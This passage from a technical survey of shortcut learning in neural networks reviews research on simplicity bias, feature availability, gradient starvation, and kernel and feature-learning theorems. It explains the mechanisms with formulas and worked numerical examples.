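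Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether feature size could explain networks' apparent preferences for certain kinds of feature. They used three shapes, three textures and four colours, and trained ResNet-18s on classes that each combined two of these features. They then tested the networks on new combinations in which the two features belonged to different classes. The networks tended to choose the class whose feature covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. After accounting for size, they found no consistent preference for colour, shape or texture.

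This is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking of colour over shape over texture. The two may be compatible because colour fills an object, whereas most of the information about shape lies along its outline. Colour would then give a stronger signal even when both features belong to the same object. Wolff and Wolff make a similar argument about texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also argues that texture covers too much of the images in a standard test of texture against shape.

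The experiments divide as follows:

| Experiment | Advantage of the preferred feature | Is it simpler in the ordinary sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, slabs | fewer linear pieces | yes |
| Hermann and Lampinen, bit strings | linear instead of XOR | yes |
| Qiu and colleagues, parities | fewer bits | yes |
| Hermann and colleagues, nesting | fewer layers to undo | yes |
| Scimeca and colleagues, coloured shapes | fewer parameters needed | probably, but the measure depends on the architecture |
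| Hermann and colleagues, amplification | larger amplitude | no |
| Hermann and colleagues, circle and square | more pixels | no |
| Wolff and Wolff, ten features | more pixels | no |

The slab experiments are the strongest evidence for a bias towards simple features in particular, because a difference in amplitude can't explain their result. Shah and colleagues gave the simple and complex coordinates equal margins and variances. In the last three rows, networks also favour features that are merely larger or stronger. Both groups of results fit a broader bias towards features that are easy to extract, and simplicity bias would be one form of it.

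The broader claim covers more of the evidence, but it may only restate the preference it is meant to explain. Hermann and colleagues avoid this circularity by deciding in advance which properties should make a feature available, then varying them.

Availability is harder to measure in existing data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) computes it from the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide networks. The measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the true label increased, so this measure doesn't fully separate availability from predictivity. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) instead estimates how many bits it takes to describe a feature's labels using a probe on the model. This description length depends on what the model already represents, so the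 same feature could be easy to extract from one model and hard to extract from another.

A network may rely on the background in a photograph of a bird because the background is simpler to recognize or because it covers more of the image. The distinction matters for the premise that spurious features are simpler than core ones. Hermann and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds suggest that area is at least part of the reason. If so, cropping the image closer to the bird should reduce reliance on the background. Cropping would help much less if the bird is hard to recognize because its shape requires a complex function.

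## Gradient starvation and kernel theory

A network may prefer the background because it is simpler or larger, but that preference alone doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the bird too. One proposed explanation is that a feature that already predicts the labels removes most of the training signal for the others.

### How one feature weakens the signal for another

Suppose the labels are $y=\pm1$ and the network outputs a single number $f$. The output margin $m=yf$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. For two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$. An example's influence on the next weight update is then proportional to

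$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This gradient weight is 0.5 at $m=0$ and about 0.007 at $m=5$. If colour has already brought an image to a margin of 5, the network learns other features from that image, such as the object's shape, about 75 times more slowly than at $m=0$.

The slowdown also grows over time. If an example's margin rises at a rate proportional to its gradient weight, the margin takes about 145 times as long to go from 0 to 10 as from 0 to 5. Learning never stops completely, but training may end long before the network learns a second feature.

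Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It occurs when the most frequent features in a dataset keep a network from learning rarer but informative ones. They also found that a network solves a classification task much faster with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, because its gradients stay strong even near convergence. But once an example's margin $m$ exceeds 1, it contributes no gradient, so it can no longer help the network learn the remaining features.

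In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues illustrate the effect with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. They trained a network with 500 hidden ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes with a gap of 0.1. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization (rescaling activations within each batch) and the Adam optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

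The two arrangements show that the network can learn the curved boundary, but they don't isolate starvation as the cause. A direct preference for simple functions would also produce a straight line whenever one fits the data and a curve otherwise.

### The formal account

To derive gradient starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues assume a very wide network, whose weights move so little during training that its output is almost a linear function of them. Let $\theta$ be the change in the weights since initialization, and let $\phi_i$ be the gradient of the output on example $i$ with respect to the weights at initialization. The output on example $i$, relative to its starting value, is $\phi_i\cdot\theta$, and the margin is $m_i=y_i\,\phi_i\cdot\theta$. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), whose entries are the inner products $\phi_i\cdot\phi_k$, stays fixed in this regime.

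The next step defines the features. Stack the vectors $y_i\phi_i$ as the rows of a matrix and take its singular value decomposition, $USV^T$. Each feature $j$ then has three parts: a direction $v_j$ in the space of weights, a strength $s_j$, and a weight $u_{ij}$ in each example $i$. The network's response to feature $j$ is

$$z_j=\sum_i u_{ij}m_i = s_j\,v_j\cdot\theta .$$

Training minimizes the logistic loss plus a weight-decay penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. This problem has no closed-form solution, so Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite the loss on each example as

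$$\log(1+e^{-m})=\max_{0<\alpha<1}\big[H(\alpha)-\alpha m\big],$$

where $H(\alpha)=-\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$. The maximum lies at $\alpha=1/(1+e^m)$, so the new variable $\alpha_i$ is the gradient weight of example $i$.

For fixed $\alpha$, the best weights are $\theta=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\phi_i$. Substituting them leaves a problem in $\alpha$ alone, and gradient ascent on it with learning rate $\eta$ gives

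$$\dot\alpha_i=\eta\left[\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i}-\frac1\lambda\sum_{j,k}u_{ij}\,s_j^2\,u_{kj}\,\alpha_k\right].$$

The second term couples the examples, because the update for one depends on the gradient weights of others that share its features. At the solution, marked with a star, the response to feature $j$ is

$$z_j^*=\frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\sum_i u_{ij}\,\alpha_i^* .$$

This equation contains the mechanism. The final response to a feature depends on its strength and on how much gradient weight remains on the examples that carry it. If another feature raises the margins of those examples, their gradient weights fall, and the response usually falls with them. Pezeshki and colleagues accordingly say that feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

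$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0 .$$

Their printed definition repeats one index, but the theorem that follows it makes this meaning clear.

The theorem covers two examples and two features. Each feature belongs mainly to one example, with $u_{11}=u_{22}=\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$, and slightly to the other, with $u_{21}=\delta$ and $u_{12}=-\delta$, where $\delta$ is small and positive. Because of this coupling, feature 1 also helps a little on example 2. If $\delta$ were zero, the equations would have an exact solution once $\log(1-\alpha)$ is replaced by $-\alpha$. Pezeshki and colleagues expand the solution to first order in $\delta$ and prove that if $s_1^2>s_2^2$, then $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2)<0$, so strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's learned response to the weaker one.

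They also solve a case with much stronger coupling, where the entries of $U$ are 0.8 and 0.6 in size. With $\lambda=1$ and $s_2$ held at 2, raising $s_1$ from 2 to 6 increases $z_1^*$ from 1.46 to 3.62 and reduces $z_2^*$ from 0.21 to 0.16. Tripling the strength of one feature thus reduces the response to the other by about a quarter. This meets the definition of starvation, but it is far from the exclusive reliance that Shah and colleagues observed.

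### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes a linearized network, two classes, weight decay, and two weakly coupled features. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning extends to more features and classes, and support this with experiments on ordinary networks.

The theorem describes the end of training, whereas the argument from gradient weights is about the speed of learning. The equation for $\dot\alpha_i$ doesn't describe the path of ordinary gradient descent, and only the final solutions are guaranteed to match.

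To first order, the effect is proportional to $\delta$, so a negative $\delta$ reverses it. Feature 1 then counts against the correct label on example 2, so strengthening the feature lowers that example's margin and raises its gradient weight, which increases the response to feature 2. Starvation therefore requires the strong feature to favor the correct label on the examples from which the network would learn the weak one.

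The features in the theorem are singular directions of the data, not properties such as colour and shape. Singular directions are orthogonal, so two of them cannot both agree with the label on every example. Suppose colour contributes an input of size $a$ and shape one of size $b$, and both always agree with the label. For a linear model, this data has only one singular direction, which combines colour and shape. In the solution, they contribute to the margin in the ratio $a^2:b^2$, so if colour is ten times as large, shape supplies about 1% of the margin. Colour crowds out shape here, but the theorem doesn't describe how, because it concerns two singular directions and this data has only one.

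Squared error gives the same ratio if the weights start at zero, because its gradient also disappears once colour has brought the output to its target. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that squared error makes a linearized network learn each singular direction independently, and they conjecture that this makes networks more robust. But learning them independently doesn't guarantee balanced use of colour and shape. Hermann and colleagues found a shortcut bias in networks trained with squared error, so starvation under cross-entropy cannot be the only cause of such biases.

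The labels affect $U$ but not the strength $s_j$, because multiplying a row by its label can only flip its sign, which leaves the singular values unchanged. Hermann and colleagues' objection that $s_j$ confounds predictivity with availability is therefore not quite right for the formal definition. Strength does combine how often a feature occurs with how large it is when it does. Simplicity matters only if simple features happen to be strong in this sense, so starvation could explain how one feature crowds out another without explaining why the simpler one wins.

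Gradient starvation is also most convincing as an explanation when the shortcut is perfect. In Waterbirds, the background disagrees with the bird in 240 of 4,795 training images. Suppose a network that relies on the background has a margin of −5 on these images and 5 on the rest. Each of the 240 then has a gradient weight of about 0.993, and together they have almost eight times as much influence as all the others. If gradient starvation were the only mechanism, the network would be expected to learn about birds from them. Sagawa and colleagues' networks did fit nearly all such training images, yet still did poorly on new ones. Explaining this requires another factor, such as a shortage of minority images or a tendency to memorize them.

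### Margin in the weights and margin in the input

Suppose gradient descent on the logistic loss, without weight decay, trains a linearized network that can separate the training data. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the one that gives the largest margin for weights of a given length. This seems to conflict with the crescent experiment, but Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the margin is measured in the network's internal representation, not in the input space.

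Consider two examples, $(0.1, 1)$ in one class and $(-0.1,-1)$ in the other. Suppose the network's internal representation multiplies the first coordinate by 100, so the examples become $(10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. The largest-margin boundary in this representation weights the transformed coordinates 10 to 1, which makes it the line $1000x_1+x_2=0$ in the original input space. Each original example is only about 0.10 from this line, although another line would be about 1.0 from both.

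The classifier maximizes its margin in an internal representation that greatly stretches the first coordinate. A small change to the input can therefore cross a boundary that is far away in that representation. This makes gradient starvation a possible cause of adversarial vulnerability, though the argument doesn't show that ordinary image networks stretch their inputs this way.

### Kernel theorems on availability

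Hermann and colleagues use kernel theory to ask when a network favours an amplified feature. They consider networks with one hidden layer. In the limit of infinite width, training such a network amounts to regression with a fixed kernel $k(x,x')$. The kernel has eigenfunctions $\phi$, which satisfy

$$\lambda\phi(x)=\int k(x,x')\,\phi(x')\,p(x')\,dx',$$

where $p$ is the data distribution and $\lambda$ now denotes an eigenvalue. The network learns eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues faster.

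In their data, feature $i$ has mean $\pm\mu_i$ in the two classes and amplification $a_i$, so the class means in the input are $\pm c$, with $c=(a_1\mu_1,a_2\mu_2)$. A linear network's kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, and this eigenfunction is proportional to $c\cdot x$. A ReLU network's approximate kernel has two such eigenfunctions. One is proportional to $c\cdot x$, and the other takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$.

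To measure bias, they rescale one feature in the formula that sets each eigenfunction's weight in the prediction, then compute how closely the new prediction aligns with the old one after normalizing both. They count the network as biased towards availability if the alignment is more sensitive to rescaling the more amplified feature.

In a linear network, rescaling can only change the size of the one eigenfunction, and normalization cancels that change. The sensitivities are therefore zero for both features, and the theorem finds no bias. In a ReLU network, rescaling can change the balance between the two eigenfunctions. The sensitivities to the two features are equal up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth, where the difference has the same sign as

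$$a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2 .$$

If the features are equally predictive, the network relies more on the more amplified one. It can also rely more on a less predictive feature if that feature is amplified enough. Under the paper's conversion from $\mu$ to predictivity, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 for this to happen.

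These results depend on approximating part of the ReLU kernel with a quadratic function and letting the variance within each class shrink to zero. Hermann and colleagues checked the results by running kernel regression on 50 training examples with both the quadratic kernel and the actual ReLU kernel, and found the same trend. This supports the quadratic approximation but is a weaker test of the variance assumption, because the standard deviation in the simulation was only 0.01, against a mean of 1 for one of the features.

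That assumption matters because, as the variance vanishes, each feature alone separates the classes perfectly, whatever its mean, so $\mu_i$ no longer measures predictivity. The linear theorem also becomes less reassuring. The predictor $c\cdot x$ gives each original feature a weight proportional to $a_i^2\mu_i$, so if two features have equal means, amplifying one by 64 gives it 4,096 times as much weight as the other. Such a network would rely almost entirely on the amplified feature by the measure Hermann and colleagues use in their experiments, yet it is unbiased by the theorem's definition. Their trained linear networks did show little bias, but squared error already explains this when the data have non-negligible variance.

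The ReLU theorem predicts the direction of a bias but does not usefully estimate its size. If two features contribute equally to $c$ and one is then rescaled by 10%, the formulas predict that the alignment changes by less than one part in a trillion, which is too small to explain the large biases in the experiments.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon object to the assumption of tiny variance because real data are widely scattered. They model the training set as a mixture of clusters, where cluster $k$ contains a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data and has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The larger clusters contain the examples on which a shortcut works.

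For a linear network, the eigenfunctions are projections $x\cdot v$ of the input onto fixed directions. Their eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_v=\sum_k\pi_k\sigma_k^2+a_v,$$

where $a_v$ is the eigenvalue of $\sum_k\pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^T$ that belongs to $v$. Directions that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

They remain more influential after training as well. If the cluster means are orthogonal and the network minimizes squared error, the direction towards cluster $k$ gets a coefficient of size

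$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\sum_i\pi_i\sigma_i^2 .$$

The following values apply the two formulas to directions that carry 95% and 5% of the data, with means of length 1.

| Average variance | Majority direction's advantage in learning speed | Majority coefficient | Minority coefficient | Ratio of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18.6 times | 0.999 | 0.980 | 1.02 |
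| 0.1 | 7.0 times | 0.905 | 0.333 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1.9 times | 0.487 | 0.048 | 10.2 |

With almost no variance, the network learns the majority direction much faster but ends up using both directions about equally. As variance increases, the difference in learning speed shrinks and the difference in final influence grows. So the feature a network learns first doesn't necessarily dominate once training is done.

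In experiments, a small ReLU network trained on four clusters showed the same pattern. The decision boundary tilted according to the clusters' weights when the variance was large, but depended only on their positions when it was tiny.

The coefficients come from the best linear fit to the data, so any method that finds this fit would produce them, with or without a bias in training. All the features in the model are also linear, so the shortcut is no simpler than the others. The analysis explains how a feature that works for most of the data can dominate, but it doesn't explain why a network would prefer the simpler of two equally predictive features.

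Lim, Kim and Moon prove that adding a strong enough penalty on the network's outputs makes the balance between features under cross-entropy approach the balance under squared error. That balance still favours the larger clusters, even though the penalty keeps the margin small. This weakens the explanation that shortcuts arise mainly because cross-entropy training maximizes the margin.

For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. In a small convolutional network, the top eigenfunctions responded to an added patch in images of digits and to the background in Waterbirds. Lim, Kim and Moon also measure the availability of a labelling $g$, a vector of $\pm1$ labels, by how well it aligns with the top eigenvectors of the kernel matrix $K$:

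$$\frac{g^TKg}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the overall size of the matrix. In a version of Colored MNIST, the colour labels scored about 0.10 higher than the true labels under cross-entropy. In Waterbirds, with a pretrained ResNet-18, the "shortcut" labels scored only about 0.02 higher.

The Waterbirds result is harder to interpret. The researchers built the shortcut labels by looking at which groups the trained network mostly got wrong, so these labels are expected to match its predictions slightly better than the true labels do. The shortcut labels differ from the true labels only for waterbirds on land, so they aren't background labels either. Only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, and a random sample of 500 images, the number used to measure availability, would contain about six of them.

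The measure can fail to detect a shortcut when the network learns another one first. Lim, Kim and Moon made the birds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Its test predictions matched the background more often than the true labels, yet the background labels consistently had lower availability. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, which is right for more than three quarters of the training images. The true labels match that constant answer more often than the background labels do, so they had higher availability.

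Pretraining can also reverse the ranking. In a dataset where 95% of cats but only 5% of dogs were dark, the shortcut labels (dark or light) had higher availability than the species labels in a network trained from scratch, and the network relied on color. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes cats and dogs, the species labels had higher availability, and the network relied on species.

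### What a fixed kernel leaves out

In the linearized theory, the kernel is set by the weights at initialization and doesn't change during training. The network can only adjust how much it uses each feature it started with. Real networks also change the features. A convolutional network can develop detectors for feathers or beaks that its initial kernel barely represents, or strengthen its existing response to colour.

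*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) contrasts the NTK regime with one in which training passes near a series of saddle points (where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum), and the network represents a more complex linear map at each one. The paper conjectures this full sequence and proves a result about the path between the first two saddle points. *An analytic theory of shallow networks dynamics for hinge loss classification* (2020) studies the transition between fixed-kernel training and feature learning in a network with one hidden layer.

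The experiments in *Gradient Starvation* were all in the feature-learning regime, which the theorem does not cover. They include tests of spectral decoupling, a penalty on the network's outputs motivated by the linearized equations. Its success there would show that the theory is a useful guide, but not that starvation works the same way when features can change.

The bias is also milder in the linearized examples than in Shah and colleagues' experiments. In the linearized examples, the weaker feature keeps some influence, such as 1% of the margin or three quarters of its earlier response. In the experiments, randomizing the complex features left even the networks' raw scores essentially unchanged. If training strengthens the features a network already uses, a modest initial advantage could grow into exclusive reliance, a process that a fixed kernel cannot represent.

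## Proofs for networks that learn their own features

Several theorems drop the fixed kernel and follow the weights as they move away from initialization. They all concern networks with one hidden layer, which up to scaling and bias terms have the form

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x),$$

where hidden unit $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and output weight $a_j$. The theorems differ mainly in how much they assume about the data.

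### A linear coordinate beside a slab

Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for a dataset called LSN, short for linear, slab and noise. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the first coordinate equals $y$. The second coordinate, a 3-slab, is 0 for negative examples and either $+1$ or $-1$, at random, for positive ones. The other $d-2$ coordinates are Gaussian noise. Either of the first two coordinates alone predicts the label perfectly.

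The network has $k$ hidden units with small random input weights, and its output weights stay fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt k$. It trains on the hinge loss for a constant number of steps, with a fresh batch at each step. With high probability, the test error is then close to zero, and the weights of every hidden unit on the linear and slab coordinates satisfy

$$|w_1|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt k},\qquad |w_2|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

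The linear weight is therefore larger than the slab weight by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. The slab weight barely changes from its random starting value and is about as small as the weight on a typical noise coordinate.

The proof uses the symmetry of the slab coordinate. Every example pushes a unit's weight on the linear coordinate in the same direction, but positive examples at $+1$ and $-1$ on the slab coordinate push the unit's slab weight in opposite directions. These opposing pushes nearly cancel unless the unit already responds more to one side than the other, which it hardly does at the start because the noise coordinates determine which examples activate it. The linear weight meanwhile grows by about $\eta/(2\sqrt k)$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After roughly $4/\eta$ steps, every training example has an output margin close to 1, so the hinge loss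 is almost zero and training ends.

Gradient starvation plays no part in this argument, because under the hinge loss the linear coordinate doesn't weaken the signal for the slab until the margins reach 1. The network fits the data using the linear coordinate before it can learn the slab.

The theorem is also asymptotic, and the explicit conditions in its proof can hold only if $d$ exceeds $10^{300}$, although the experiments showed the same behaviour with 50 dimensions. The linear coordinate has an advantage besides simplicity, because the classes are 2 apart on it and only 1 apart on the slab. Shah and colleagues write that the result still holds with a much smaller linear margin, but the theorem as stated fixes both margins.

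### Independent features

Morwani and colleagues extend the result from one dataset to a family. They define simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input. Let $P$ project the input onto a subspace with far fewer than $d$ dimensions, and let $P_\perp$ project onto everything orthogonal to it. A network $f$ has the bias if

- $f(Px+P_\perp x')\approx f(x)$ for any two examples $x$ and $x'$, so replacing everything outside the subspace makes almost no difference, and
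- another model can reach high accuracy from $P_\perp x$ alone.

The second condition is essential because a linear classifier that averages a hundred features also depends on a single direction, even though it uses all hundred features.

In their data model, the coordinates are independent given the label. One coordinate separates the classes linearly, with positive examples at $\gamma$ or above and negative ones at $-\gamma$ or below. No other coordinate separates them linearly, because each can be 0 for negative examples and both $+1$ and $-1$ for positive ones. At least one of these nonlinear coordinates must still determine the label.

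The theorem concerns an infinitely wide network trained on cross-entropy by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If $\gamma\ge1$ and training converges under some technical conditions, the final network is, up to scale,

$$f(x)=\frac{(1+\gamma x_1)_+-(1-\gamma x_1)_+}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}},$$

where $(z)_+$ means $\max(0,z)$. Only $x_1$ appears, however many other coordinates could have given the label.

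The proof relies mostly on an earlier theorem by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach, which implies that such a network, if it converges, reaches the largest output margin possible for weights of a given size. Morwani and colleagues then only have to identify that solution. They construct a particularly hard set of examples, with $x_1=\pm\gamma$ and every other coordinate at $\pm1$ or 0, and show that no hidden unit does better on it than one that uses $x_1$ alone. Weight on the other coordinates mostly adds terms with random signs, which cancel.

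As in the crescent experiment, a large output margin doesn't guarantee a large input margin. With $\gamma=1$ and 100 nonlinear coordinates, the learned boundary, $x_1=0$, is at distance 1 from these examples. Opposite classes are $\sqrt{104}\approx10.2$ apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5.1 from each.

The condition $\gamma\ge1$ matters because it makes the simple feature also the larger one, as in LSN. The classes are at least 2 apart on the simple coordinate, while each complex coordinate has examples from opposite classes no more than 1 apart. A companion theorem for the fixed-kernel regime requires a larger advantage, $\gamma\ge7$, and a narrower dataset. There too, the predicted label depends only on $x_1$, so this bias doesn't require the network to learn features.

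Morwani and colleagues also tested their definition on the outputs of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50, which gives 2,048 numbers per image. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on these outputs and looked for a small subspace that determined its predictions.

| Dataset | Dimensions kept | Accuracy | Accuracy with the rest swapped | Accuracy with the kept part swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
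| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a few dimensions determine most predictions, and a second model trained on the remaining dimensions was also accurate. But swapping those remaining dimensions still changed the raw scores by 25% to 39%, so the invariance is weaker here than in the slab experiments.

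It also does not show reliance on a spurious feature. If the Waterbirds figures come from the standard, balanced test set, a network that used only the background would score 50%, so the three dimensions must carry a good deal of information about the bird.

### Early clustering on arbitrary data

Tsoy and Konstantinov assume almost nothing about the data, and get a weaker conclusion. They train both layers by gradient flow on cross-entropy, starting from very small weights. While the outputs are near zero, every example has a gradient weight of one half, so the hidden units don't affect one another. Each follows the same function of its own direction $v$,

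$$G(v)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x_i),$$

which measures how well a unit pointing in that direction agrees with the labels. (The proof uses a slightly smoothed ReLU.) A unit turns towards a direction where $|G|$ is large and grows exponentially at the rate $|G(v)|$.

They prove that units either line up with a direction that maximizes $|G|$ or remain negligible. These directions depend on the data, not the network's width, so a network with thousands of units can behave like one with only a few. They also prove that this pattern lasts until the weights reach ordinary size, provided no training example is orthogonal to any of these directions.

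The result depends mostly on the small initialization. Suppose two units start at the same size and one grows 10% more slowly than the other. The faster one is only about 4 times larger when it has grown a millionfold, but 100 times larger when it has grown by a factor of $10^{20}$. The theorem takes the limit in which the starting weights go to zero, so even a slight advantage becomes overwhelming.

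This explains why a network might use few directions, but not why they should correspond to simple features. If we drop the noise coordinates from LSN and let the linear coordinate be $\pm a$ instead of $\pm1$, then $|G|$ is $a/4$ in the linear direction and at most $\sqrt{1+a^2}/8$ in directions where the slab determines which positive examples activate the unit. The linear direction has the larger $|G|$ only if $a$ is above about 0.58. At $a=0.5$, where the classes are equally far apart on both coordinates, units that rely mainly on the slab grow 12% faster. So early clustering favours whichever direction agrees most strongly with the labels, and amplitude can outweigh simplicity. In the full LSN dataset, the many noise coordinates favour the linear feature by hiding the slab at the start of training.

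To analyze the end of training, Tsoy and Konstantinov assume more structured data, with an XOR pattern in which positive examples cluster around two opposite points on one axis and negative examples around two opposite points on another. The directions toward these four points are then the only maximizing directions. If a network with four units converges to a symmetric solution, a large network converges to the same four directions, and its units that point elsewhere become negligible by comparison. They support the assumption about the four-unit network with partial proofs and simulations. The bias gets stronger late in training in the sense that other directions lose their remaining influence, but this dataset contains no spurious feature.

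They therefore conjectured that features from the middle of training would transfer better to new data, and tested this on ten-class MNIST-CIFAR. The photograph's class became harder to recover late in training: between epochs 64 and 256, the accuracy of a lightly regularized linear classifier fell by about 8 percentage points. Without regularization, it didn't fall, but the classifier needed coefficients about 50 times larger. The information about the photographs apparently remained but had shrunk relative to the information about the digits. The test used only one dataset, with a perfect shortcut, so stopping early might help much less elsewhere.

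### An XOR signal with a linear shortcut

None of these theorems covers a shortcut that is simpler but less reliable than the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this case from initialization to final test accuracy.

Each input is a string of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, so it is $+1$ when the first two values differ. This is the XOR signal, and neither value predicts the label without the other. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a minority share $q$ of examples, where it has the opposite sign. The remaining values are random. Every coordinate has the same amplitude, and the XOR signal gives the correct label on every example, so the shortcut's only advantage is that it is linear.

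The network trains both layers by SGD on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at each step. Its weights start at a small scale $\theta$. The main conditions are that the network is wide enough, the learning rate and $\theta$ are small enough, and

$$q\ll\frac{1}{\log d}.$$

After about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, or slightly fewer for larger $\theta$, the following holds with high probability for a large constant $C$:

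$$\text{majority accuracy}\ge1-d^{-C},\qquad\text{minority accuracy}\le d^{-C}.$$

As $d$ grows, the network becomes perfect on the majority and wrong on nearly all of the minority. Margalit Glasgow had proved that the same kind of network learns XOR from about $d$ examples, up to powers of $\log d$, when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's result holds at that sample size, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. With a much smaller $\theta$, the network in their theorem trains on far more data and still doesn't learn XOR.

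The proof follows each unit's weight on the shortcut, $w_{\rm sp}$, and its weight in the direction useful for XOR, $w_{\rm sig}$, through three stages.

In a very short initial alignment stage, the sign of each unit's shortcut weight comes to match the sign of its output weight. From then on, every unit that responds to the shortcut pushes the output towards the answer the shortcut predicts.

**Rapid growth.** Up to constant factors, the weights then change at each step by

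$$\Delta|w_{\rm sp}|\approx\eta\,(|w_{\rm sp}|+\theta),\qquad \Delta\|w_{\rm sig}\|\lesssim\eta\,\|w_{\rm sig}\|+\frac{\eta\,\theta\,(\log d)^C}{\sqrt d}.$$

Both grow exponentially, and the shortcut doesn't yet slow the signal's growth. They differ in their last terms because the shortcut correlates with the label by itself, so it pushes even a unit with no weight on it. XOR gives a unit a useful push only to the extent that the unit already combines $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a random unit in high dimensions barely does. The shortcut's head start is of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. By the end of this stage, which takes about $\log\log(d)/\eta$ steps, the network already predicts from the shortcut alone.

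**Suppression.** The rest of training is much longer, and the question is whether XOR can catch up. The output margin is now close to some value $m$ on majority examples and close to $-m$ on minority ones. With $\psi(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$, the shortcut weight changes by about

$$\Delta w_{\rm sp}\approx\eta\,w_{\rm sp}\,\big[(1-q)(1-\psi(m))-q\,\psi(m)\big].$$

Gradient starvation occurs in this network, which learns its own features. Majority examples strengthen the shortcut, while minority examples weaken it. As $m$ grows, majority examples contribute less to the gradient and the shortcut grows more slowly. The network also learns XOR mainly from majority examples, so XOR's growth rate shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$.

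The condition that $q$ shrinks as $d$ grows is necessary only for this last stage, not for the earlier ones, in which the network learns the shortcut first. The proof needs the shortcut to keep growing until $m$ reaches about $\log\log d$, when each majority example has a gradient weight of about $1/\log d$. If $q$ were larger than that, the minority would start to outweigh the majority in the gradient. For a million dimensions, $1/\log d$ is about 7%. The 5% minority in Waterbirds is not far below that, so the theorem gives little guidance about such a dataset.

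### When the minority share stays fixed

With a constant $q$, the shortcut stops growing once the pushes from the two groups cancel, at a margin of

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Both groups still favour XOR, however, because it is right on all of them. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealized version with a single unit, and find that the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R=2q(1-q)\,m^*.$$

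If it starts at a small value $w_0$, it overtakes the shortcut after a time of about $\log(\sqrt{m^*}/w_0)/R$. The values below come from these formulas with $w_0=0.001$.

| Minority share | Margin where the shortcut stops growing | Growth rate of XOR | Time to overtake, relative to a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.0018 | 236 |

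On this account, the network eventually relies more on XOR than on the spurious feature at any fixed minority share, and making counterexamples rarer only delays this. The theorem's near-zero minority accuracy would then be partly due to when training stops.

The simulations broadly agree with the theory. With 100 dimensions, ten hidden units and batches of 5,000, the shortcut weights rose and then fell when the minority share was large enough, and several units learned XOR around step 500, after about 2.5 million fresh examples. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Its units had split into two subnetworks, one for XOR and one for the shortcut, and the shortcut subnetwork never disappeared entirely. A larger minority share produced a larger XOR subnetwork.

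LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. The idealized analysis doesn't quite match the simulations, because it puts both features in one unit, while different units learned them in the simulated networks. A proof would have to explain how the units divide between the features.

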